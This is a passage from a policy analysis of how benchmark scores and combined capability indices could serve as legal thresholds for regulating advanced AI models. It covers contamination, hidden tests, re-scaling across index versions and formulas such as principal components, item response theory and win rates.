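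The proposal would forbid providers from actively training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score. Authorities would detect violations through statistical analysis or whistleblowers. Accidental contamination would not break this rule, but it could distort the score just as much.

Contamination usually raises a model's score, so it may subject a model to the additional duties when its capabilities do not warrant them. But if contamination inflates the reference model's score, the threshold would be too high, and an equally capable model with clean training data would stay below it and avoid those duties.

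Hidden tests reduce the problem. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40% of its index. It raised the weight to 45% in the next version, partly through 657 unpublished office tasks from the software company Zapier. Only the solutions are private for CritPt, a physics test, and an official server marks the answers. A provider could run such a test itself and submit the results, but it could also pay physicists to solve the questions.

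If the tests are hidden, a provider can no longer calculate in advance whether the law applies to it. An authority could reduce this problem by using a public suite for provisional self-assessment and a hidden suite of the same kind to confirm results near the threshold. A model that did much better on the public questions would probably have been trained on them. Hobbhahn and colleagues similarly suggest using hidden test sets to detect models that are too closely fitted to the public questions or whose developers have held back their performance.

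Hidden questions may not stay hidden, because an outside tester who runs a closed model through its normal online interface sends the questions to the provider's computers. The authority would need either a binding promise that the provider will not keep them or new questions for every round.

### How new tests change the scale

Suppose a suite consists of an easy test and a moderately difficult one, and the score is their average. A model that gets 96% on the first and 60% on the second scores 78. The authority then replaces the easy test with a hard one, on which the model gets 30%. Its score falls to 45, although the model has not changed. A threshold of 70 would have covered the model before the replacement but not afterwards.

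To keep the line at the same level of capability, the authority has to link the old scale to the new one. Exam boards do this when they compare results from different years. One method is to run the same models on both suites, as in this invented example:

| Model | Score on the old suite | Score on the new suite |
|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 30 |
| Q | 70 | 36 |
| R | 80 | 50 |

The old threshold was 70. A straight line through the results for P and R converts that to 40 on the new suite, but Q scored exactly 70 on the old suite and 36 on the new one. A new model that scored 38 would be above the threshold if the authority used Q's result and below it if the authority used the line through P and R. To avoid suspicion, the authority should choose the method before it knows which models the choice will affect.

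If the law defines the line as the score of a reference model, the authority only has to test that model again to get the new line. With Q as the reference, the new line is 36. But companies phase out old models. In the first half of 2026, this forced Artificial Analysis to replace two of the AI models that mark its tests. An authority could choose an open-weight model as its reference and keep a copy, or require the developer to preserve access to the model.

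If no model has been run on both the old and new suites, tests that appear in both can link their scales. Suppose a reference model scored 80 on test A and 60 on test B, so the line was set at the average, 70, and its developer then withdrew the model. The new suite keeps B but replaces A with C. A new model scores 70 on B and 40 on C, an average of 55. It leads the reference model by ten points on B. Assuming the same lead on C, the reference model would have scored 30 there, so the line on the new scale is the average of 60 and 30, or 45.

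This calculation fails if something other than ability explains the lead on B. If the new model had seen questions from B and its true lead was two points, the reference model would have scored about 38 on C, and the correct line would be 49. An authority can reduce such errors by using many models and several common tests, but only if it replaces no more than a few tests at a time.

One part of the Artificial Analysis index already uses a common model as a reference. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, rates models partly by comparing their work directly, much like chess ratings. Artificial Analysis fixes the rating of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its medium setting, at 1,000. It then subtracts 500 from each model's rating and divides by 2,000, so GPT-5.5 gets 0.25, which contributes 3.75 points to the index. Adding other models doesn't change GPT-5.5's rating, but the company may still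 change the reference values as models improve.

### The same models on successive versions

The index as a whole has no such anchor. It is a weighted average of whichever tests are current, and scores fell sharply when Artificial Analysis introduced harder ones in September 2026. Claude Opus 5 fell from a leading 63 points on version 4.1.1 in August to 51 on version 4.3 a month later, and GPT-6 Astra fell from 61 to 53. The table adds two models whose earlier scores Artificial Analysis (2026) published in July and two whose earlier scores Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about the index, recorded in August.

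| Model | Version 4.1 or 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | −12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53 | 36 | −17 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | 38 | −14 |

No single correction converts scores from the old version to the new one. Subtracting 12 points gives the right result for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it leaves GPT-6 Astra four points too low and DeepSeek V4 Pro five points too high. The two lowest-scoring models lost the most, so stretching the scale as well as shifting it would fit better. Even then, some models would be in the wrong order, because Claude Opus 5 was ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the old version and behind it on the new one, and the two lowest models also changed places.

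Suppose a law had applied to every model with more than 55 points on the current version of the index. On 7 June it would have covered seven models, according to MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the ranking. Nine days later, a new version of the index reduced Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from 57.2 to 46 and GPT-5.5 from 60.2 to 55, exactly the threshold. More capable models passed 55 over the summer. In early September the highest score on version 4.3 was 53, so the law would have covered no models.

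GPT-6 Astra would have come under the law on its release, but changes to the tests would have taken it out within about a week and later brought it back, so its provider would have had to stop and restart its legal duties. The model scored 57 on version 5 at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

These shifts matter less to the index's intended readers, who want to compare the models available today. A law could avoid the worst of them by naming a fixed version. The authority would then have to keep that version working, including the AI models that grade the answers, and its tests would eventually become too easy.

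The Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from Epoch AI, has changed much less between editions. Its statistical method estimates test difficulty and model ability together, which places new tests on the existing scale. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one, about 16 points above GPT-4. A change of 0.4 would matter only to a model very close to the regulatory threshold, but its provider could still object that a recalculation had changed the model's legal status.

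Evidence that models tend to rank similarly on different benchmarks is somewhat reassuring. Hobbhahn and colleagues cite such findings and argue that the underlying abilities depend fairly little on the exact tests. Successive versions of the Artificial Analysis index partly support this, since the strongest models mostly stayed near the top. But a broadly stable ranking is not enough for a trigger if models near the threshold change places.

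### Who decides, and how often

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a multidisciplinary group of experts could recommend benchmarks and develop new ones where necessary. The responsible authority would make the final choice and would have considerable discretion. It would decide whether a test is accepted widely enough, whether its format is easy to use, whether it costs too much and how much faulty questions lower the maximum score.

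These decisions affect companies differently. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied on version 4.3, but Claude Fable 5.1 did better on AA-Briefcase and GPT-6 Astra did better on AutomationBench-AA, the test with Zapier's office tasks. Giving more weight to either test could break the tie. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol grew from four points on version 4.2 to six on version 4.3, although only two tests had been replaced. Providers near a legal threshold would have good reason to lobby for tests that suit them. The authority should therefore publish its reasons for each choice and exclude experts with a financial interest in the outcome.

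Naming a private index in the law would save the authority work, but a company would then control who is regulated. Artificial Analysis also uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to mark some of its tests. It divides the AA-Briefcase marking among the three companies' models so that none can consistently give its own family higher marks. An authority would struggle to defend a decision in court if the result depended on one company's model giving a rival's report the higher mark.

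Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend a review every six months, which would cover the benchmarks, the instructions for running them and the threshold score. Artificial Analysis revises its index much more often, and issued nine versions between January and November 2026, four of them in September. By October, the company had removed, replaced or revised all nine tests in the June version. It had deliberately delayed changes during several major model releases to keep the index stable, then brought some forward because frontier models were improving so quickly.

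EU law would make even a six-monthly schedule difficult. Under Article 97 of the AI Act, the European Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object to a delegated act before it takes effect, and either can extend the period by another three, making the wait alone as long as the interval between revisions. The Commission might put the selection criteria, the formula and the linking method in the delegated act and publish the list of tests separately. Providers would then know how the tests could change, but a company might challenge the list, arguing that it effectively decides who is regulated.

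Developers also plan models many months ahead. A company that starts training in January may face tests that the authority chooses in July. A long notice period would help the company prepare, but would also give it more time to train its model for the tests. The authority could announce the kinds of tasks early and keep the questions secret until the assessment.

The authority could instead score each model on the suite in force at its release and keep that result until the provider changes the model. Similarly, Artificial Analysis freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating for the index when it adds the model. This approach would protect providers from a reversal like the one GPT-6 Astra would have gone through. But providers of two equally capable models could have different duties because one model came out a month later, unless the authority links the two suites accurately.

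If an audit finds errors in a test on the scale of those in SWE-bench Verified, the authority should be able to suspend the test immediately rather than at the next scheduled review. It should also be able to recalculate the threshold from the remaining tests and re-examine models whose status depended on the suspended test.

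## Combining many results into one score

Once an authority has chosen its benchmarks, it needs a formula that turns each model's results into one score. The formula determines how much each benchmark counts and how far a good result on one benchmark can make up for a poor result on another (called compensation).

### The 33-model table

Hobbhahn and colleagues illustrate their proposal with results for 33 models, as of February 2025. The table below gives each model's results on four benchmarks in per cent, the plain average of the four, and, in the last column, the score from the proposal's formula. The models are listed in order of that score.

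| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Plain average | Proposal's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2 | 66.2 | 95.2 | 97.0 | 84.4 | 3.107 |
| o1-preview | 81.3 | 71.7 | 73.0 | 95.1 | 80.3 | 2.792 |
| o1-mini | 73.9 | 59.6 | 88.0 | 93.9 | 78.9 | 2.525 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.3 | 61.1 | 71.5 | 86.0 | 73.7 | 2.099 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3 | 55.1 | 66.2 | 88.4 | 71.5 | 1.827 |
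| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.5 | 56.1 | 56.6 | 93.9 | 71.0 | 1.779 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.4 | 53.5 | 61.4 | 82.3 | 66.4 | 1.337 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 71.4 | 44.9 | 60.3 | 82.3 | 64.7 | 1.108 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5 | 43.9 | 47.6 | 90.2 | 63.8 | 0.993 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7 | 41.9 | 55.6 | 86.6 | 63.5 | 0.942 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63.2 | 44.4 | 52.1 | 87.8 | 61.9 | 0.798 |
| Nova Pro | 68.8 | 43.9 | 49.2 | 81.7 | 60.9 | 0.739 |
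| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2 | 35.9 | 45.2 | 82.9 | 59.3 | 0.523 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.4 | 44.4 | 37.7 | 81.1 | 58.2 | 0.493 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62.9 | 34.3 | 46.8 | 86.0 | 57.5 | 0.301 |
| Mistral Small | 64.2 | 33.8 | 46.8 | 77.4 | 55.6 | 0.147 |
| Nova Lite | 59.6 | 38.4 | 38.0 | 83.5 | 54.9 | 0.096 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.2 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 74.4 | 53.4 | −0.023 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.6 | 36.4 | 33.6 | 82.3 | 52.2 | −0.173 |
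| Llama 3 70B | 61.0 | 36.9 | 25.5 | 77.4 | 50.2 | −0.326 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 56.8 | 38.4 | 28.5 | 70.7 | 48.6 | −0.450 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 46.7 | 50.0 | 27.1 | 63.4 | 46.8 | −0.510 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 49.3 | 29.8 | 44.2 | 72.6 | 49.0 | −0.527 |
| Nova Micro | 46.5 | 26.3 | 44.6 | 75.6 | 48.3 | −0.646 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.8 | 29.8 | 47.7 | 57.9 | 44.3 | −0.934 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7 | 31.3 | 21.5 | 64.6 | 43.5 | −0.969 |
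| Ministral 8B | 43.0 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 72.6 | 39.2 | −1.468 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.3 | 39.3 | 73.3 | 15.2 | 34.0 | −1.752 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.0 | 10.6 | 25.3 | 65.2 | 37.0 | −1.800 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.0 | 28.3 | 28.3 | 22.0 | 32.2 | −1.930 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9 | 7.1 | 26.5 | 22.6 | 26.5 | −2.658 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 80.5 | 21.8 | −3.477 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 39.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.8 | −3.963 |

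Hobbhahn and colleagues present the table as a proof of concept with many known faults. DeepSeek-R1 ranked near the bottom because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer, and they suspect that other models had similar problems. The GPQA-diamond scores support that suspicion. The test offers four answers per question, so guessing should score about 25%, yet Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview all scored below 11%. Llama 2 7B, a small, early model, also appears to beat o1-preview at mathematics.

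Hobbhahn and colleagues used a statistical method to estimate a few missing results from the rest of the table, but they do not mark the estimates. The table gives both Llama 2 models 39.3% on GPQA-diamond, which is the average of the other 31 models, so those two figures are probably estimates.

### The plain average

The simplest formula puts every result on a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them. For GPT-4o, the average is (0.735 + 0.439 + 0.476 + 0.902) / 4 = 0.638. A gain of ten percentage points on any benchmark fully compensates for a loss of ten on any other.

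Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a version of this formula as a simpler alternative to their main method. The authority could derive the weights statistically, which in their example gives each benchmark almost exactly a quarter of the weight, or set them by its own view of what matters. They expect the simpler score to lose very little accuracy and recommend it if public understanding is the priority.

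Even with equal weights, someone has to decide which raw score on each test counts as 0. If GPQA-diamond's scale starts at the 25% that guessing would earn, GPT-4o's 43.9% becomes 25.2%. Each additional percentage point on the test then adds 1.33 points to the rescaled result, so a gain on the test raises the combined score by a third more than it would without rescaling. The authority therefore has to state each test's floor and ceiling as precisely as its weight.

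Benchmarks with equal weights can also have unequal influence on the ranking. MATH-level-5 and MMLU-Pro each make up a quarter of the average, but MATH-level-5 does much more to separate GPT-4o and the models above it because their scores on it are further apart.

### The first principal component

The proposal's main method is principal component analysis, a standard technique for summarising many related measurements with a few numbers. It starts from a table of models and their results and has three steps.

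To combine tests with different units, the authority first standardises the results on each benchmark. It subtracts the average of all the models' results from each result and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results spread. A standardised result of 1 means a model is one standard deviation above the average.

The next step is to find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the standardised results that varies most between models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always produce more variation. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this component as general capability, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. The component captures 69% of the variation in their table, and the score leaves out the rest.

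Finally, the authority projects each model onto the component, which means multiplying its standardised results by the weights and adding them up. The calculation for GPT-4o looks like this:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o's result | Average of the 33 models | Standard deviation | Standardised result | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.735 | 0.574 | 0.203 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
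| GPQA-diamond | 0.439 | 0.393 | 0.153 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.476 | 0.445 | 0.218 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| HumanEval | 0.902 | 0.725 | 0.235 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

The contributions add up to 0.99. A model with average results on all four tests would score 0, and a negative score means below average for this group of models.

A provider does not need to repeat all these steps. Once the averages, standard deviations and weights are fixed, they reduce to one equation:

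Score = 2.60a + 3.27b + 2.30c + 1.98d − 5.25

Here a is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, b on GPQA-diamond, c on MATH-level-5 and d on HumanEval, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

For GPT-4o, the four products are 1.911, 1.436, 1.095 and 1.786. They add up to 6.227, and subtracting 5.25 leaves 0.977. The published score is 0.993. The difference comes from rounding, because the proposal prints the coefficients to two decimal places but uses more in the calculation. Rounding alone could shift GPT-4o's score by up to about 0.018.

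The gap is small but could matter in law. If the threshold were GPT-4o's published score and providers used the printed equation, GPT-4o itself would fall below the threshold. An authority should therefore publish coefficients with enough decimal places and use those same coefficients to calculate the threshold.

#### Nearly equal weights

The weights, as shares of their total, are 0.264 for MMLU-Pro, 0.251 each for GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, and 0.233 for HumanEval. Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that no benchmark is much more informative than another and that a simple average would correlate strongly with their score.

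However, the weights are nearly equal only for standardised results. In the equation, a percentage point on GPQA-diamond counts 1.65 times as much as one on HumanEval, because the 33 models' results are closer together on GPQA-diamond. A model that loses ten points on GPQA-diamond needs to gain 16.5 on HumanEval to keep the same score. As in the plain average, a gain on one benchmark can fully offset a loss on another, but the size of the gain needed depends on how widely these models' results are spread on each benchmark.

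The statistical weights also don't reflect danger. Benchmarks get high weights when their results rise and fall together. If an authority added a test of hazardous biological knowledge and its results correlated only weakly with those of the other tests, it would get a low weight, even if the authority considered it the most important test in the suite. A benchmark on which stronger models do worse could even get a negative weight, so a better result on it would lower the overall score.

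#### Dependence on the pool

The averages, standard deviations and weights come from the pool of models in the table. A different pool would give GPT-4o a different score, even if its results stayed the same.

Faulty rows can change the equation a lot. Four models scored below 23% on HumanEval: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 2 13B. The other 29 scored above 57%. Without those four, the standard deviation on HumanEval would fall from 23.5 points to 9.8. If the component's weights stayed the same, each percentage point on HumanEval would count 2.4 times as much in the equation. In practice the weights would shift too, so the authority would have to recalculate everything.

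Hobbhahn and colleagues report that removing models at random barely changes the ranking. The scores still change, so the authority has to recalculate the reference model's score whenever it changes the pool. It should check for failed test runs before recalculating.

Missing results are another difficulty, because the equation needs all four. Replacing a missing result with the benchmark's average adds nothing to the score, which penalises a strong model. For example, replacing o3-mini's result on MATH-level-5 with the average would lower its score from 3.11 to 1.94.

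#### Where the method came from

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto developed this use of principal components in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They wanted to predict how well language models would perform without the expense of training a series of models for the purpose, so they used the published results of existing models.

According to Hobbhahn and colleagues, the 2024 study found that three components, related to general capability, reasoning and programming, explained 97% of the variation between models. Within a family of similar models, the components rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, so researchers could use smaller models to predict the results of larger ones.

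Hobbhahn and colleagues changed the purpose from prediction to classification and kept only the first component. In their table, the first three components explain 93% of the variation. They caution that nobody has fully demonstrated how to interpret the components and that a deeper analysis is necessary.

### Latent ability and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Examiners often have to compare students who took different tests. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, solves this by estimating each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. Ability is latent, meaning that it is estimated from the results rather than observed directly.

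*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI models, using whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Google DeepMind funded the work, and some of its staff co-authored it. The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on this method and now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

#### The curve

The index assumes that a model's expected result on a benchmark follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

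Expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Each AI model has a single ability value, which is its index score, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with ability around that point. Models far above the difficulty score close to 100% and models far below it score close to 0%, so the benchmark cannot separate the models within either group well.

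Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

| Ability | Expected result on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected result on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a model's expected result from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of ability on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models with abilities near 145 better, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

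#### A small example

Suppose that a new model scores 59% on WeirdML and 48% on ARC-AGI. Each result can be turned back into an ability with the formula

Ability = difficulty + ln(result / (1 − result)) / slope

where ln is the natural logarithm. WeirdML gives 145.4 + 0.364/0.08, or about 150. ARC-AGI gives 145.4 − 0.080/0.21, or about 145. One model cannot have two abilities, so the method looks for the single value whose expected results are closest to the actual ones.

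Ho and colleagues measured how closely expected results matched actual ones by summing the squared differences between them. For the new model, the best-fitting ability is about 145.6. This is much closer to the ability implied by its ARC-AGI result because ARC-AGI has the steeper curve, so its expected results change faster with ability. At an ability of 150, the model would be expected to score 72% on ARC-AGI, 24 points more than it did. At 145.6, it would be expected to score about 50% on both tests, which is nine points below its actual result on WeirdML but only two points above its actual result on ARC-AGI.

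A gain on one benchmark can still offset a loss on another. Near this level of ability, losing one point on ARC-AGI cancels a gain of about 2.6 points on WeirdML. This ratio changes along the curves, so once a model is close to 100% on an easy benchmark, another point there has little effect on its combined score.

#### Estimating everything at once

The example takes the difficulties and slopes as given, but in practice the method has to estimate them together with the abilities. It can do this when models have scores on several of the same benchmarks. If most models do worse on one benchmark than on another, the first is more difficult.

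Results for two models in Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* show how a benchmark's curve is determined. GPT-5 nano has an index score of 138.8 and got 8% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while GPT-5 mini has an index score of 142.0 and got 19%. If these index scores were exact, FrontierMath's slope would be about 0.31 and its difficulty about 147. With more models, the points no longer lie exactly on one curve, so the method looks for the best overall fit.

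Ho and colleagues began with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. They then adjusted all the values to reduce the squared differences, with a small penalty for extreme values. They used no information about training compute, release dates or developers.

Epoch AI has since replaced this procedure with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each ability. The published score is the mean of that range, with an interval that should contain the true value with 90% probability. The new procedure also estimates how noisy each benchmark's results are and gives noisier benchmarks less influence. It assumes that results vary less when the expected result is near 0% or 100%.

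#### Fixing the scale

The results alone do not determine the numbers on the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave the expected results unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Someone therefore has to choose two values to set the scale.

Ho and colleagues anchored their scale to WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, by giving it a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. They found that anchoring the scale to a different benchmark made very little difference to the estimated abilities.

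The index uses two AI models as anchors, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* specifies GPT-5 at its medium setting. A legal rule would also need to specify the setting, because the same model can do better with more time to reason. The anchors have no uncertainty on this scale because every other model is measured relative to them.

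A score of 145 means nothing on its own, but differences between scores have some meaning. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) uses the index to measure how far the models in academic studies are behind the frontier. It gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a score of 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 149.9, a gap of about eight points between two models from the same company that differ by a major version and a product tier.

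Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Epoch AI notes that the difficulties reflect how hard tasks are for AI models on average, so a task that people find easy can have a high difficulty. The scale therefore does not compare models with people.

#### Missing results

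The method does not need a result for every model on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 results for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations. The calculation leaves out the missing combinations, so nobody has to invent values for them.

In the WeirdML and ARC-AGI example, a model with an ability of 150 should score 59% on one test and 72% on the other. If its provider ran only one test, the model's average would be 59% or 72%, depending on which. Its estimated ability would be about 150 either way, though much less certain than an estimate based on both tests.

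Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Epoch AI now requires at least four results between 10% and 90%, because results outside that range are weak evidence of a model's ability. A very capable model could fail this requirement if it scored above 90% on almost everything, and regulators could not use the index as a trigger for it until someone ran harder tests.

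The method also cannot correct for a provider that publishes only its best results. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running some benchmarks itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards. An authority could avoid it by requiring every provider to run the same tests.

#### How well the index works

The curves predict results fairly well. They explained 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% for those with more than 25. The largest errors occur when a model is unusually strong or weak in one area, which a single ability score cannot represent.

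Ho and colleagues also compared their combined scores with METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model can complete at a given success rate. The researchers fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The combined score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath explained 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon.

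This is evidence that combining benchmarks gives a better measure of general ability than most single tests do. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures rise with almost every new generation of models, and that alone can produce a strong correlation. The time horizons also come from software tasks, so a correlation with them doesn't show that the score reflects other abilities.

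The shape of the curve is an assumption chosen for convenience. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data about as well. They acknowledge that the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet done well.

Methods that treat each benchmark as one unit, including the plain average, would count a benchmark roughly twice if an authority split it into two similar halves, even though the questions would be the same. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* avoids this problem in its analysis of single questions by estimating a difficulty for each one, but many benchmarks do not publish the question-by-question results this requires.

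### Average win rate

A win rate is the share of other models that a model beats on a benchmark. To combine several benchmarks, the authority calculates a model's win rate on each one and takes the average. Win rates depend only on how the models rank, so the benchmarks can use any units.

The table lists 32 models besides GPT-4o. GPT-4o beats 26 of them on MMLU-Pro, 19 on MATH-level-5 and 28 on HumanEval. On GPQA-diamond it beats 20 and ties with Nova Pro, which counts as half a win. GPT-4o therefore has 93.5 wins in 128 comparisons, an average win rate of 73%.

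The calculation ignores the size of each win or loss. On MATH-level-5, GPT-4o scores 0.1 percentage points below Llama 3 8B and 47.6 below o3-mini, and each counts as one loss. A tiny improvement can therefore raise a model's score when many other models have similar results, while a large one may have no effect when few do.

Whether a gain on one test offsets a loss on another also depends on the other models in the comparison. A model that falls from first to second on one test and overtakes one more model on another keeps the same win rate, regardless of how many percentage points each score changed.

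Under this formula, whether a model crosses a fixed threshold would depend heavily on which other models are in the pool. Adding ten models that beat GPT-4o on every benchmark would lower its win rate from 73% to 56%, while adding ten that lost to it on every benchmark would raise it to 79%. A company could therefore affect a competitor's legal status by releasing several models. The authority could prevent this by freezing the pool, but new models that beat everything in it would then all have a win rate of 100%, and the score could no longer distinguish between them.

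The authority can handle missing results by comparing two models only on benchmarks where both have results. But this would favor a model whose missing comparisons are with strong models.

### From the minimum to the maximum

The plain average belongs to a family of formulas called generalised means, which differ in how much compensation they allow. For n results x₁ to xₙ, the general formula is

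M = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The authority chooses the exponent p. With p = 1, the formula is the plain average. A lower exponent gives more influence to the weakest results, and a higher one gives more to the strongest. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n results. The score approaches the lowest result as p goes to negative infinity and the highest as p goes to positive infinity.

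The table applies the family to GPT-4o and to the two models from the opening example, which have the same plain average.

| Formula | Exponent | Results of 80 and 40 | Results of 60 and 60 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −∞ | 40.0 | 60.0 | 43.9 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 58.4 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 56.6 | 60.0 | 61.0 |
| Plain average | 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 63.8 |
| Quadratic mean | 2 | 63.2 | 60.0 | 66.6 |
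| Maximum | ∞ | 80.0 | 60.0 | 90.2 |

The balanced model scores higher than the uneven one if the exponent is below 1, and lower if it is above 1. With the geometric mean, if a model's result on one test halves, its result on another has to double to keep the score the same.

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, combines ten measures, including planning, memory and tool use, with a weighted geometric mean. The paper describes the composite as non-compensatory because it penalises uneven models. But high results can still offset a low one unless the low one is 0, which makes the whole score 0. Only a score equal to the lowest result rules this out completely, because improving the other results cannot raise it.

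The right exponent depends on the purpose of the law. If the duties are meant for broadly capable models, a low exponent makes sense because a serious weakness keeps the score down. If legislators worry that one outstanding ability alone could cause harm, a high exponent is better. The EU definition does not settle which exponent to use, since it does not require a model to match the most advanced ones in every area.

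A low exponent also makes it easier to stay under the threshold on purpose, because a provider needs to spoil only one result. If GPT-4o scored 0 on HumanEval, its geometric mean would fall to 0, while its plain average would fall from 63.8 to 41.3.

Both extremes also depend heavily on the difficulty of the tests. HumanEval gives the highest result for 29 of the 33 models, so the maximum would mostly measure performance on the easiest test. To identify outstanding abilities, an authority would first have to adjust for difficulty, for instance by comparing each result with the reference model's. It could not use the standardised results from the proposal, because some are negative and the geometric mean does not work with negative numbers.

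### Choosing a formula for a legal trigger

| Formula | Compensation | Missing results | Dependence on other models | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Complete, point for point | Require an extra rule | None | Very easy |
| First principal component | Complete, at fixed exchange rates | Need estimates | Through the averages, spreads and weights | Easy with a published equation |
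| Latent ability | Varies along the curves | Drop out of the calculation | Through the estimated curves and scale | Possible with published curves and software |
| Average win rate | Depends on the number of rivals overtaken | Drop out, but may distort the score | Direct | Requires every rival's results |
| Geometric mean | Limited by the weakest results | Require an extra rule | None | Very easy |

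For a provider that wants to know whether it has additional duties, the most serious problem is that a model's score can depend on other models. A competitor's release should not change the score. Epoch AI acknowledges that values in its index may shift slightly as new results arrive, even for models whose own results have not changed. This problem is worst for the average win rate.

The authority can remove most of this dependence from the principal component by freezing the equation until the next review. The equation then works like an average with unusual weights. The two formulas give similar rankings for the stronger models in the table, so the authority needs a reason to choose the more complex statistical method. The clearest advantage of that method is that it can combine tests with different units, but all four benchmarks in the example already use percentages.

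If the law requires every provider to run the whole suite, missing results should be rare, and a plain average is probably enough for a single round of assessments. The case for a latent-ability model is stronger when providers have run different tests or the authority replaces part of the suite, because the model's curves put results from different benchmarks on the same scale.

Providers can still assess themselves under such a model. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes calculating separate scores for mathematics and software engineering by keeping the difficulties and slopes from the general index fixed and re-estimating only the abilities. An authority could likewise publish a fixed set of curves and a short program. The provider in the earlier example would then enter 59% and 48% and get 145.6, without needing any other model's results.

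## Setting the line and moving it

A formula gives each model a score, but an authority still has to decide what score triggers extra duties. The EU definition doesn't say which models count as the most advanced or how close another model has to come to them. Experts also use terms like "frontier" loosely. Bommasani and colleagues named eight noteworthy frontier models of March 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 3.3. Epoch AI's September 2026 table for the Epoch Capabilities Index puts those two almost 20 points apart, which is more than the highest score rose in the year after March 2025.

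### Five possible rules

| Rule for the line | What the authority chooses | What moves the line |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a reference model | The model and its version | A decision to change the reference |
| Value from a risk analysis | The harm and the capability it requires | New evidence about the danger |
| Fixed distance below the best model | The number of points | Every new record |
| Time lag behind the best model | The number of months | Every new record, after the delay |
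| Gap in the distribution | How wide a gap must be | Any release that fills or opens a gap |

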